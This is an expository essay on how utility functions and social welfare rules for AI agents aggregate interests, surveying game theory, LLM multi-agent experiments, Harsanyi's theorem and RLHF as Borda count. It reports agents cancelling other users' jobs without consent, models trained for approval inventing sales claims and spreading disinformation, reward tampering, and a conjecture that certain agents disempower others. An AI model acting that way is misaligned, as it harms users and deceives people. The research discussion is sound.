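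One of Roff's examples relies on egoistic reasoning, although Roff offers it as a case of act utilitarianism going wrong. Someone thinks about pushing to the front of a queue because she values her time and would enjoy not waiting, and if everyone reasoned like that there would be no queues. Suppose ten people are ahead of her and each takes a minute to serve. Pushing in saves her ten minutes and makes each of them wait one minute longer, so the gains and losses cancel. A utilitarian who counts everyone's minutes equally therefore has no reason to push in, whereas someone who counts only her own pleasure does it anyway.

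Ethical egoism, the view that each agent has reason to promote only its own welfare, is therefore the closer match, though an inexact one. Reward is a number, and the mathematics doesn't require the agent to feel anything when it receives it. Designers can also compute the reward from everyone's welfare, in which case the agent will choose what a utilitarian would until it gets the chance to tamper with the reward signal.

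### Shared aims and separate aims

Philosophers separate these cases more exactly by distinguishing between agent-neutral and agent-relative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970 and Derek Parfit gave it its present name in 1984. In Parfit's version, a moral theory is agent-neutral if it gives all agents the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. Nagel looked at the principle behind a reason. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend. If the principle behind it is "do what will make someone happy", phoning a stranger who would enjoy it as much is just as good, so the principle is agent-neutral. If the principle is "do what will make your friend happy", it refers to whoever is acting, so it is agent-relative. By this test, egoism is agent-relative and utilitarianism is agent-neutral.

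Some philosophers dislike these definitions because they doubt that morality consists of general principles. Their doubt is not a problem here, because a utility function is by definition a general principle.

Write $r_i(o)$ for the reward that agent $i$ receives in outcome $o$, $w_j(o)$ for the welfare of person $j$, and $c(i)$ for the client whom agent $i$ serves. Then the three options from the start of this section are

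$$u_i(o) = r_i(o), \qquad u_i(o) = w_{c(i)}(o), \qquad u_i(o) = \sum_j w_j(o).$$

(A plain sum is only one way to combine people's welfare, and it assumes that a unit of welfare means the same for each person.) The agent's index $i$ appears on the right-hand side of the formulas for reward and for the client's welfare, but not in the sum. Two copies of a reward-maximising program can therefore come into conflict, because each maximises the reward arriving at its own input. If the program maximises the sum instead, both copies rank all outcomes identically, so they can get in each other's way only if their beliefs differ or they fail to coordinate.

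An assistant wholly devoted to its client has an agent-relative utility function, even though it isn't selfish in the everyday sense and may give no weight to its own reward. Two such assistants seeking the last appointment of the day for their clients will compete for it as hard as two egoists would. People often want this kind of partiality, as when they hire a lawyer, and Roff points out that agent-neutral utilitarianism can't explain special duties such as those of parents to their children. Roff adds that the neutral standpoint tends to guard against preferences whose satisfaction would harm other people.

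### Subtracting the costs to others

Economists usually start from the agent's own utility and then correct for its effects on everyone else. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, notes that the standard rule, choose the lottery $L$ with the highest $E[U(L)]$, implicitly assumes no externalities, meaning effects on people other than the chooser. Naudé's amended rule subtracts them:

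$$L^* = \arg\max_L E[U(L) - C(L)]$$

where $C(L)$ stands for the external costs or benefits of the choice. Naudé calls allowing for such effects a formidable problem, and two difficulties show up even in tiny examples.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it can when the agent maximises $U - C$, its own utility minus the harm it does to others, and only $U$ is multiplied. Suppose one schedule has a utility of 8 and does 3 units of harm to others, while another has a utility of 6 and does none. The agent compares 5 with 6 and chooses the harmless schedule. If $U$ is doubled and $C$ is not, it compares 13 with 12 and chooses the harmful one. A designer who rescales $U$ for some technical reason therefore also changes how much weight the agent gives to other people's interests.

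The other is what goes into $C$. $U - C$ is the sum of everyone's welfare if $U$ is the agent's or client's own welfare and $C$ covers everyone else, includes benefits as negative costs and uses the same units as $U$. If $C$ includes only harms, the agent avoids hurting people but has no reason to help them. It would never pay into a common fund that mostly benefited others, because refusing to pay adds nothing to $C$.

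### How much concern cooperation takes

A designer might hope to compromise by giving the agent some concern for others, though less than for itself. The prisoner's dilemma shows what this buys. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Let each player's utility be its own payoff plus $a$ times the other's. The utilities are then:

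| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 + 3a$ | $5a$ |
| Defect | $5$ | $1 + a$ |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when $3 + 3a > 5$, which means $a > 2/3$. Against a defector, it is better when $5a > 1 + a$, which means $a > 1/4$. So if $a$ is below 1/4, defection is better whatever the other player does, and if $a$ is above 2/3, cooperation is always better. Between those values, the best reply is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

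Each threshold is the ratio of the change in a player's own payoff to the change in the other player's. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, so the threshold is 1/4 and a little concern for the other player is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Defecting on a cooperator raises the player's payoff by 2 and lowers the cooperator's by 3, so it takes more concern, a threshold of 2/3, for the player to keep cooperating.

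Raising $a$ from 0 to 1/2 therefore produces a different game. If neither player randomises, its stable outcomes have one player cooperating and the other defecting, for payoffs of 0 and 5. Two identical agents with no way to settle which of them cooperates might choose at random. At $a$ = 1/2, the random strategy that is a best reply to itself cooperates two times in three, so both players defect in one game in nine on average. At $a$ = 1, the players have the same utility function, the total payoff, and both cooperate.

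With more players, self-interest and the common good can move further apart. In a public goods game, each of $n$ players has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by $m$ and divides it equally among all the players. A contributor gets back only $m/n$ of her unit, so a self-interested agent contributes only if $m/n$ exceeds 1. The group as a whole gets back $m$, so an agent that maximises total welfare contributes if $m$ exceeds 1. An agent that gives each of the others a weight of $a$ contributes if

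$$\frac{m}{n}\bigl(1 + a(n-1)\bigr) > 1.$$

For $m$ = 2, a contributor loses 0.5 units in a group of 4 and 0.97 units in a group of 64. The weight $a$ above which contributing is worthwhile rises from 1/3 to 0.49. An agent with $a$ = 0.4 would therefore contribute in the small group and keep its unit in the large one, even though its utility function is the same in both.

### Strategies for selfish and collective aims

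Researchers have tested language models on these games. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three smaller commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. Half the prompts called for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program, so that hundreds of agents could run at once. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game.

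All the games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The public goods game had a multiplier of 2. In the collective-risk game, everyone received 2 units if at least half the players gave up 1 unit each. In the common-pool game, players harvested a resource that regrew only if enough of them held back.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude, played in groups, and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. The table gives the average over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the game allows and 100% at the highest.

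| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each contribution adds exactly one unit to the total, so the welfare figure is also the share of moves that were contributions. It fell from 65% to 4%. The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better, because the lowest total there occurs when the group falls one contributor short, and a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%.

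Willis and colleagues think that group selection sustained cooperation in the small groups. Within any one group, a free-rider earns more than a contributor, since both get the same share of the pot but only the contributor put anything in. But among groups of four, some will by chance consist entirely of collective agents, and these do so well that other users copy them. That hardly ever happens in groups of 64. So even if a developer ships an agent whose utility function counts everyone's welfare, its users may drop it for one that earns them more. The strength of this effect depends on how readily users copy each other, and the simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs, and communication between agents.

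Different models also produced different strategies from the same instruction. Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and Gemini's 39% when tested against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short public goods game. Groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare in that game, while groups of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the minimum. A selfish player can sensibly cooperate in a repeated game if it expects the others to reciprocate, so this result doesn't show that Gemini misinterpreted "selfish".

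Collective aims did not guarantee a good collective result either, because agents that share a goal still have to work out who does what. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 that ran only Gemini's collective strategies reached about half of the possible welfare. In the collective-risk game, where only half the group needed to contribute, the collective strategies contributed too much.

### Telling a model that only its own payoff matters

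A player who contributes to a common pot may care about the others, or may just be doing what the game's wording suggests. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell which. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, an average of 20 each, the players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, they lose those units with probability $p$.

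Nobody receives the contents of the pool, so when $p$ is zero, a contribution lowers the giver's payoff and helps no one. An agent will therefore contribute nothing, whether it maximises its own payoff or everyone's. Under the original prompt, four of the five models contributed anyway. Huynh and colleagues then replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones, and in a further version added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Each figure in the table is the average contribution per player, out of 40, over ten games.

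| Model | Neutral wording, no risk | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% risk | Own payoff stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal almost eliminated pointless giving by Claude and Gemini, reduced it in Qwen and barely changed it in Grok. Most of the models still did not maximise their payoff. At 10% risk, members of a group that pays nothing keep an expected 36 units each, against 20 if everyone pays a fair share, yet Claude and Gemini paid the fair share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

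A strong aversion to risk could explain paying 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but not paying when the outcome is already settled. In another test, five scripted partners always paid the maximum, which was enough to reach the target without any help. After the pool had passed the 120-unit target, Grok still contributed an average of 16.2 units per game and Qwen 8.1. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt didn't show the running total. In a rerun of the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly gave the right answer when asked separately which strategy paid more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

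Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection among the five models, and their results qualify the bleak finding from Willis and colleagues. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. But when a population of 30 formed random groups of six, selection at 50% and 90% risk favoured Gemini, which contributes exactly its share. A larger population can therefore help cooperation, even though larger groups harm it.

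All of these experiments state a payoff in the prompt. The model may follow, misread or ignore that text, so it isn't the same thing as the model's utility function. An experimenter can conclude that the model isn't maximising the stated payoff if its choices conflict with that payoff in ways that neither risk nor arithmetic can explain. Choices that fit the payoff are much weaker evidence that the model is maximising it, because a habit of splitting things equally, or of doing what the prompt seems to call for, would produce many of the same choices. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal and had no version that told the models to maximise the group's payoff, so the drop at zero risk might come from stating any clear goal.

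Wording can change choices even when the payoffs and the goal stay fixed. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared resource, with a number already filled in. A self-interested player would take about 18 tokens if the other players reasoned the same way, and the group does best when each player takes about 11 or 12. On average across the models, filling in a number made them more likely to choose it. This held for all six numbers tested, including 26, which is neither the self-interested choice nor the best one for the group. The same model could follow the number closely under one phrasing and almost ignore it under another. A utility function that depended only on the payoffs would not produce that pattern, so results from a single prompt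 are poor evidence about what a model would do in deployment.

### One agent per user or one agent for everyone

Real assistants work from users' requests rather than payoff tables. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all the users with a team of agents that each served one user. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

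| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

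Much of the evidence suggests that the agents failed by doing too little for their own clients, rather than by pursuing their clients' interests at the group's expense, as in the prisoner's dilemma. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An agent trying to maximise its own client's payoff would at least have submitted the client's jobs. In the clinic, many agents put urgent patients on a waiting list or booked them for a later day when they should have displaced a routine appointment.

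The remedies support this reading. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents never to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if it came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rates, though each patient still had a separate agent. In group orders, the problem was often timing. Someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only about half to two thirds of the time. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the change.

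The computing budget comes closest to a real conflict over whose interests count, because the agents had to rank different users' jobs, which they mostly didn't do. Adding a team lead that had no jobs of its own and aimed to maximise total value helped at every team size. With an explicit instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In other teams, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a team can achieve a high total even when some users lose work without their consent.

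A coordinator also sees every request and controls every action, so it differs from a team in more than its aims. The experiment therefore measures the loss from giving each user a separate agent, without isolating how much of that loss comes from giving each agent a separate utility function.

### Models tuned to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had each write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the two messages. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages, and in a second method also trained them to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the results for false or harmful content. These are the figures for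 the second method:

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Wins against untrained version | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
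| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is a real increase from a low base, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Across both models, both training methods and five kinds of harm, the rate of harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In the other two, Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less honest. The baseline is the same models without this extra training, so some of the change may come from the training itself and not from competition.

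In Naudé's terms, the training rewarded $U$, the seller's or candidate's success, and left out $C$, the harm to people who believed something false. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. The simulated customers compared the two pitches without seeing that description, so they could not detect the made-up claim, and a pitch that won through a false claim counted as much as one that won honestly. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. A utility function based on the buyers' welfare would have to depend on what happened after the sale, such as whether they kept the product, but the simulation ended at the choice between pitches.

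## Combining many people's welfare into one number

A designer who wants an agent to serve everyone it affects must choose a social welfare function, which combines people's welfare levels into one number. Telling the agent to maximise welfare is not enough, because each outcome has a separate welfare level for each person.

One of the clinic's schedules treats easy cases first and gives the two groups gains of 9 and 1. Another treats the sickest first and gives each group a gain of 4. The utilitarian rule, which adds the gains, favours the first schedule by 10 to 8. Nash welfare, which multiplies them, favours the second by 16 to 9. Maximin, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible, also favours the second, by 4 to 1.

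A designer can also combine rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. If the clinic required a gain of at least 2 for each group, an agent choosing between these two schedules by their sum would have to pick the sickest-first schedule. Raising that minimum as far as possible turns the rule into maximin. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify starting from a weighted sum by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

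### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about a fixed set of people and lotteries over outcomes that affect them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives it three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
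3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto principle.)

It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of

$$U(o) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(o), \qquad a_i > 0,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and $a_i$ is a fixed weight.

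This example shows why multiplying the groups' utilities fails. Suppose each group's utility equals its health gain, and the clinic can either toss a fair coin between gains of (9, 1) and (1, 9) or give each group 4.5 for certain. The toss has an expected gain of 5 for each group, so the Pareto principle requires the agent to choose it. An agent that maximises the expected product chooses the certain option instead, because 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 and either result of the toss scores 9. If the agent multiplies the groups' expected gains, the toss scores 25 and the agent chooses it. But the agent then rates the toss above both of its possible results, which it considers equally good, and this violates the independence axiom.

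Critics have attacked both key premises. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to society as a whole. When two people want a prize that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, even if the two possible results are equally good. Other critics reject the Pareto principle for lotteries because they value equality in itself, and the coin toss between the two groups is certain to leave one with 9 and the other with 1. Weakening the Pareto principle slightly doesn't help these critics much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates it only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

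Harsanyi also argued for the sum with a thought experiment in which someone chooses for society while having an equal chance of being any of its members. If the clinic's two groups are equally large, this person's expected gain is 5 under easy cases first and 4 under sickest first. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar position of ignorance to argue for maximin, which picks sickest first. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) attributes the difference to when equality matters, because Harsanyi's chooser treats people equally before anyone knows which person they will be, while Rawls's protects them from extreme deprivation afterwards.

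### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Utilitarians add up welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from rankings of gambles. The economist Amartya Sen argued that these utilities might not be the same quantity as welfare. Suppose the patients are so cautious about risk that their utilities are the square roots of their health gains. The total for easy cases first is then 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 9 + 1 = 10, and the total for sickest first is 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 4 + 4 = 8, so the two policies tie. If welfare is simply health gain, an agent that adds these utilities satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises but isn't a utilitarian, because it doesn't rank the policies by total welfare.

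Harsanyi replied that anyone who ranks policies by a sum of people's utilities, but refuses to call those utilities welfare, is engaged in a "camouflage operation". Sen thought that people can judge the size of differences in welfare by introspection, without considering gambles. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) traces Sen's criticism to the view that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory only ranks outcomes, whereas utilitarianism requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

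Greaves sides with Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no definite scale for comparing the size of two gains in the same life, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. On her view, the dispute is about what a word means. Even if she is right, a designer still has to decide whether the numbers being added should measure health or how patients feel about gambles, since the two can lead to different schedules.

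Greaves concedes another objection. The theorem supports only a weighted sum, and nothing in its premises fixes the weights.

### The choice of scale

If we multiply every gain of the second group by some number $k$, easy cases first scores $9 + k$ and sickest first scores $4 + 4k$. The sum therefore switches to sickest first once $k$ exceeds 5/3, even though neither group's preferences have changed. The other rules also have scale problems, as the table shows for positive $k$ and $c$.

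| Rule | Original choice | Second group's gains multiplied by $k$ | $c$ added to each of the second group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Easy cases first | Sickest first once $k$ > 5/3 | No change |
| Product | Sickest first | No change | Easy cases first once $c$ > 1.4 |
| Maximin | Sickest first | Easy cases first once $k$ > 4 | Easy cases first once $c$ > 3 |

Multiplying the groups' utilities removes the need for a common unit, but it requires a zero point for each group. Maximin compares utility levels directly, so it needs both a common unit and zero points.

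People's choices for themselves cannot reveal $k$, because rescaling a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities changes none of that person's choices. Those choices determine the ratios between the person's own gains and losses, but not how one person's gains compare with another's.

Designers therefore have to bring in a common unit from outside, and each of the usual ways has a cost.

One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is to set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. A person who cares only mildly about the result then counts as much as someone whose life depends on it. The ranking also depends on which options are available. While the untested scheme is available, both groups' possible gains run from 0 to 12, and easy cases first scores 0.83 against 0.67 for sickest first. If the clinic drops the scheme, the ranges shrink to 0 to 9 for one group and 0 to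 4 for the other, and sickest first scores higher, at 1.44 against 1.25.

Another method is to scale each person's utilities so that they add up to 1 across all the options. When the options are "easy cases first", "sickest first" and a falsified log, "sickest first" wins by 1.11 to 0.89. But the result changes if someone lists "sickest first" three times, in trivially different versions. Together, those versions take up more of each group's fixed total, and "easy cases first" wins narrowly, by 0.505 to 0.498.

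Governments often use a shared measure instead. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives two examples. Britain's National Health Service counts life-years weighted by their quality, which assumes that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it, and richer people can pay more. These units stay the same when the available options change. Choosing one is still a moral judgement, and a designer who does so should record it as such.

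### When the agent affects how many people exist

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. With a fixed population, total and average welfare rank the agent's options in the same order, because the average is the total divided by a constant. The rankings can differ when the agent's choices affect who is born or who survives, as they might if the agent allocates fertility treatment.

A hundred people with a welfare of 1 each have a higher total than ten people with a welfare of 8 each (100 versus 80), but a lower average (1 versus 8). An agent that maximises the total therefore prefers the larger group. For any population of very happy people, it will prefer some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.

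Averaging avoids this problem but creates others. If ten people are each at 8, adding ten more people with good lives at 6 lowers the average to 7, while adding one person in misery at −2 lowers it only to 7.09, so the agent prefers to add the miserable person. If the agent averages over only the people alive at the time, it can also raise its score by letting its worst-off patients die.

### Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives

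No cleverer formula will satisfy everyone, because philosophers have proved that certain plausible requirements conflict. Eckersley takes the simplest such theorem from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. With illustrative numbers, it goes like this:

1. Begin with ten people at a welfare of 100. Raise them to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. Everyone's life is worth living and the original ten are better off, so the result is not worse.
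2. Now give everyone 2. If the crowd is large enough, this is at least as good, because a modest loss of welfare for a few has bought equality and a gain for many.
3. Give everyone 3. This is better, since all of them gain and they remain equal.
4. But the original ten people at 100 were at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that the crowd at 3 is better than the original ten, which contradicts step 4. So any utility function over populations must violate at least one of the four requirements. Total welfare violates the fourth, and average welfare violates the first.

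Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense, and he offers two replacements. The agent could have a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle open, because transitivity would settle a single open comparison. Alternatively, the agent could assign probabilities to the possible orderings. Every ordering breaks at least one of the requirements, so in a cycle of $n$ requirements, at least one has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being broken, which is 25% or more for the four above. Such an agent might act only when one option is clearly more likely than the rest to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

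Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a machine that accepts one of the unwelcome conclusions while there is no consensus, even though some philosophers defend the Repugnant Conclusion. He also doubts that the agent could escape the problem by learning its values from people, since people's pairwise judgements contain the same cycle. A weighted mix of total and average welfare doesn't work either, because a weight that seems sensible for today's population would let the total far outweigh the average in a much larger one. He argues that these problems matter even for today's limited systems, since hospital software already trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

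A harder problem for Eckersley is that an agent can be uncertain about the right utility function and still maximise one. The agent described earlier, which learns its utility function from reward, is unsure which candidate is true, so it maximises their weighted average. That average is also a utility function, so it is certain to break one of the four requirements. Eckersley's proposal therefore relies on the rule for stopping and asking to protect the requirements, and the agent needs a person to ask who can do better than it can.

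Partial orders carry a different risk. Suppose the agent can't rank X against Y, or Y against a slightly worse version of X. If it treats unranked options as interchangeable, it may swap X for Y and then Y for the worse X. Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that those with uncertain objectives mostly won't.

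### How reward models aggregate raters

Many developers of language models never write down a social welfare function, but they use one anyway. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences implies some rule for collective decisions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score for each answer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

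$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

This gives all raters the same scores $r$ and treats their disagreements as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ and the data don't record how, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting adjusts each score until the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

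Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C. Answer B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B highest, although a majority prefers A to both B and C.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how strongly the raters feel. In the third column of the table, raters in the larger group value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and raters in the smaller group value them at 0, 10 and 9. In the last column, the values are 10, 1 and 0 for the larger group and 0, 2 and 1 for the smaller. The rankings and comparisons are the same in both cases.

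| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Average utility if most raters like B nearly as much as A | Average utility if nobody likes B much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6.0 | **6.0** |
| B | **70%** | **9.4** | 1.4 |
| C | 20% | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no deterministic method can recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Borda count does recover the order if raters differ only by well-behaved random noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers. It gets the order wrong when a minority has much more at stake. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns not to mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

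Raters can also gain by lying under Borda count. If the 60% who like A claim to rank B last, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking a rater at random and following that rater's preferences removes this incentive, provided that utilities are linear in known features of the answers. However, the outcome then depends only on the chosen rater's preferences, no matter how much everyone else loses.

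The hidden difference can also be in what raters were asked to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. They also trained a model on the combined data to estimate a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut how often this model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness.

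The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks an answer below one that every rater likes less. If developers first reduce the raters' labels to a majority vote on each pair, answers are instead ranked by how many of these votes they win, which would put A on top. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that RLHF follows majorities when a single rater labels each pair, but each majority is then only one person's opinion.

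With only one comparison from each rater, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough, under mild structural conditions, to work out the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then maximise the sum or product of people's utilities, or apply any other rule for combining them.

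### How far average utility can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. With a distortion of 2, users could get only half the average utility they could have had. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, where $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the option they prefer. A user picks the best possible answer over the worst 73% of the time at $\beta$ = 1 and 99% of the time at $\beta$ = 5.

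If each user gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta$ = 1, 2.53 at $\beta$ = 5 and 5.00 at $\beta$ = 10. It may seem odd that more reliable raters make things worse. But a rater who always picks the better option makes the same choice whether the difference is tiny or enormous, and the hesitation of less reliable raters carries information about its size.

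An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It chooses a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. When $\beta$ is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the one they started from, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. These are worst cases, and Nash learning isn't better for every population. In the example with three answers, it would choose A, which is wrong if most raters like B nearly as much.

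*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, reaches a more favourable conclusion about RLHF. It analyses a version that clips the rewards, and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. Without this mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can reduce the risk of exponential loss by collecting comparisons on the starting model's own answers.

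An average can also hide a badly served minority. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model give different answers to different users, and achieve the optimal distortion bound for every group in a list of overlapping groups at once. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so it got about 93% of its best achievable average instead of 78%.

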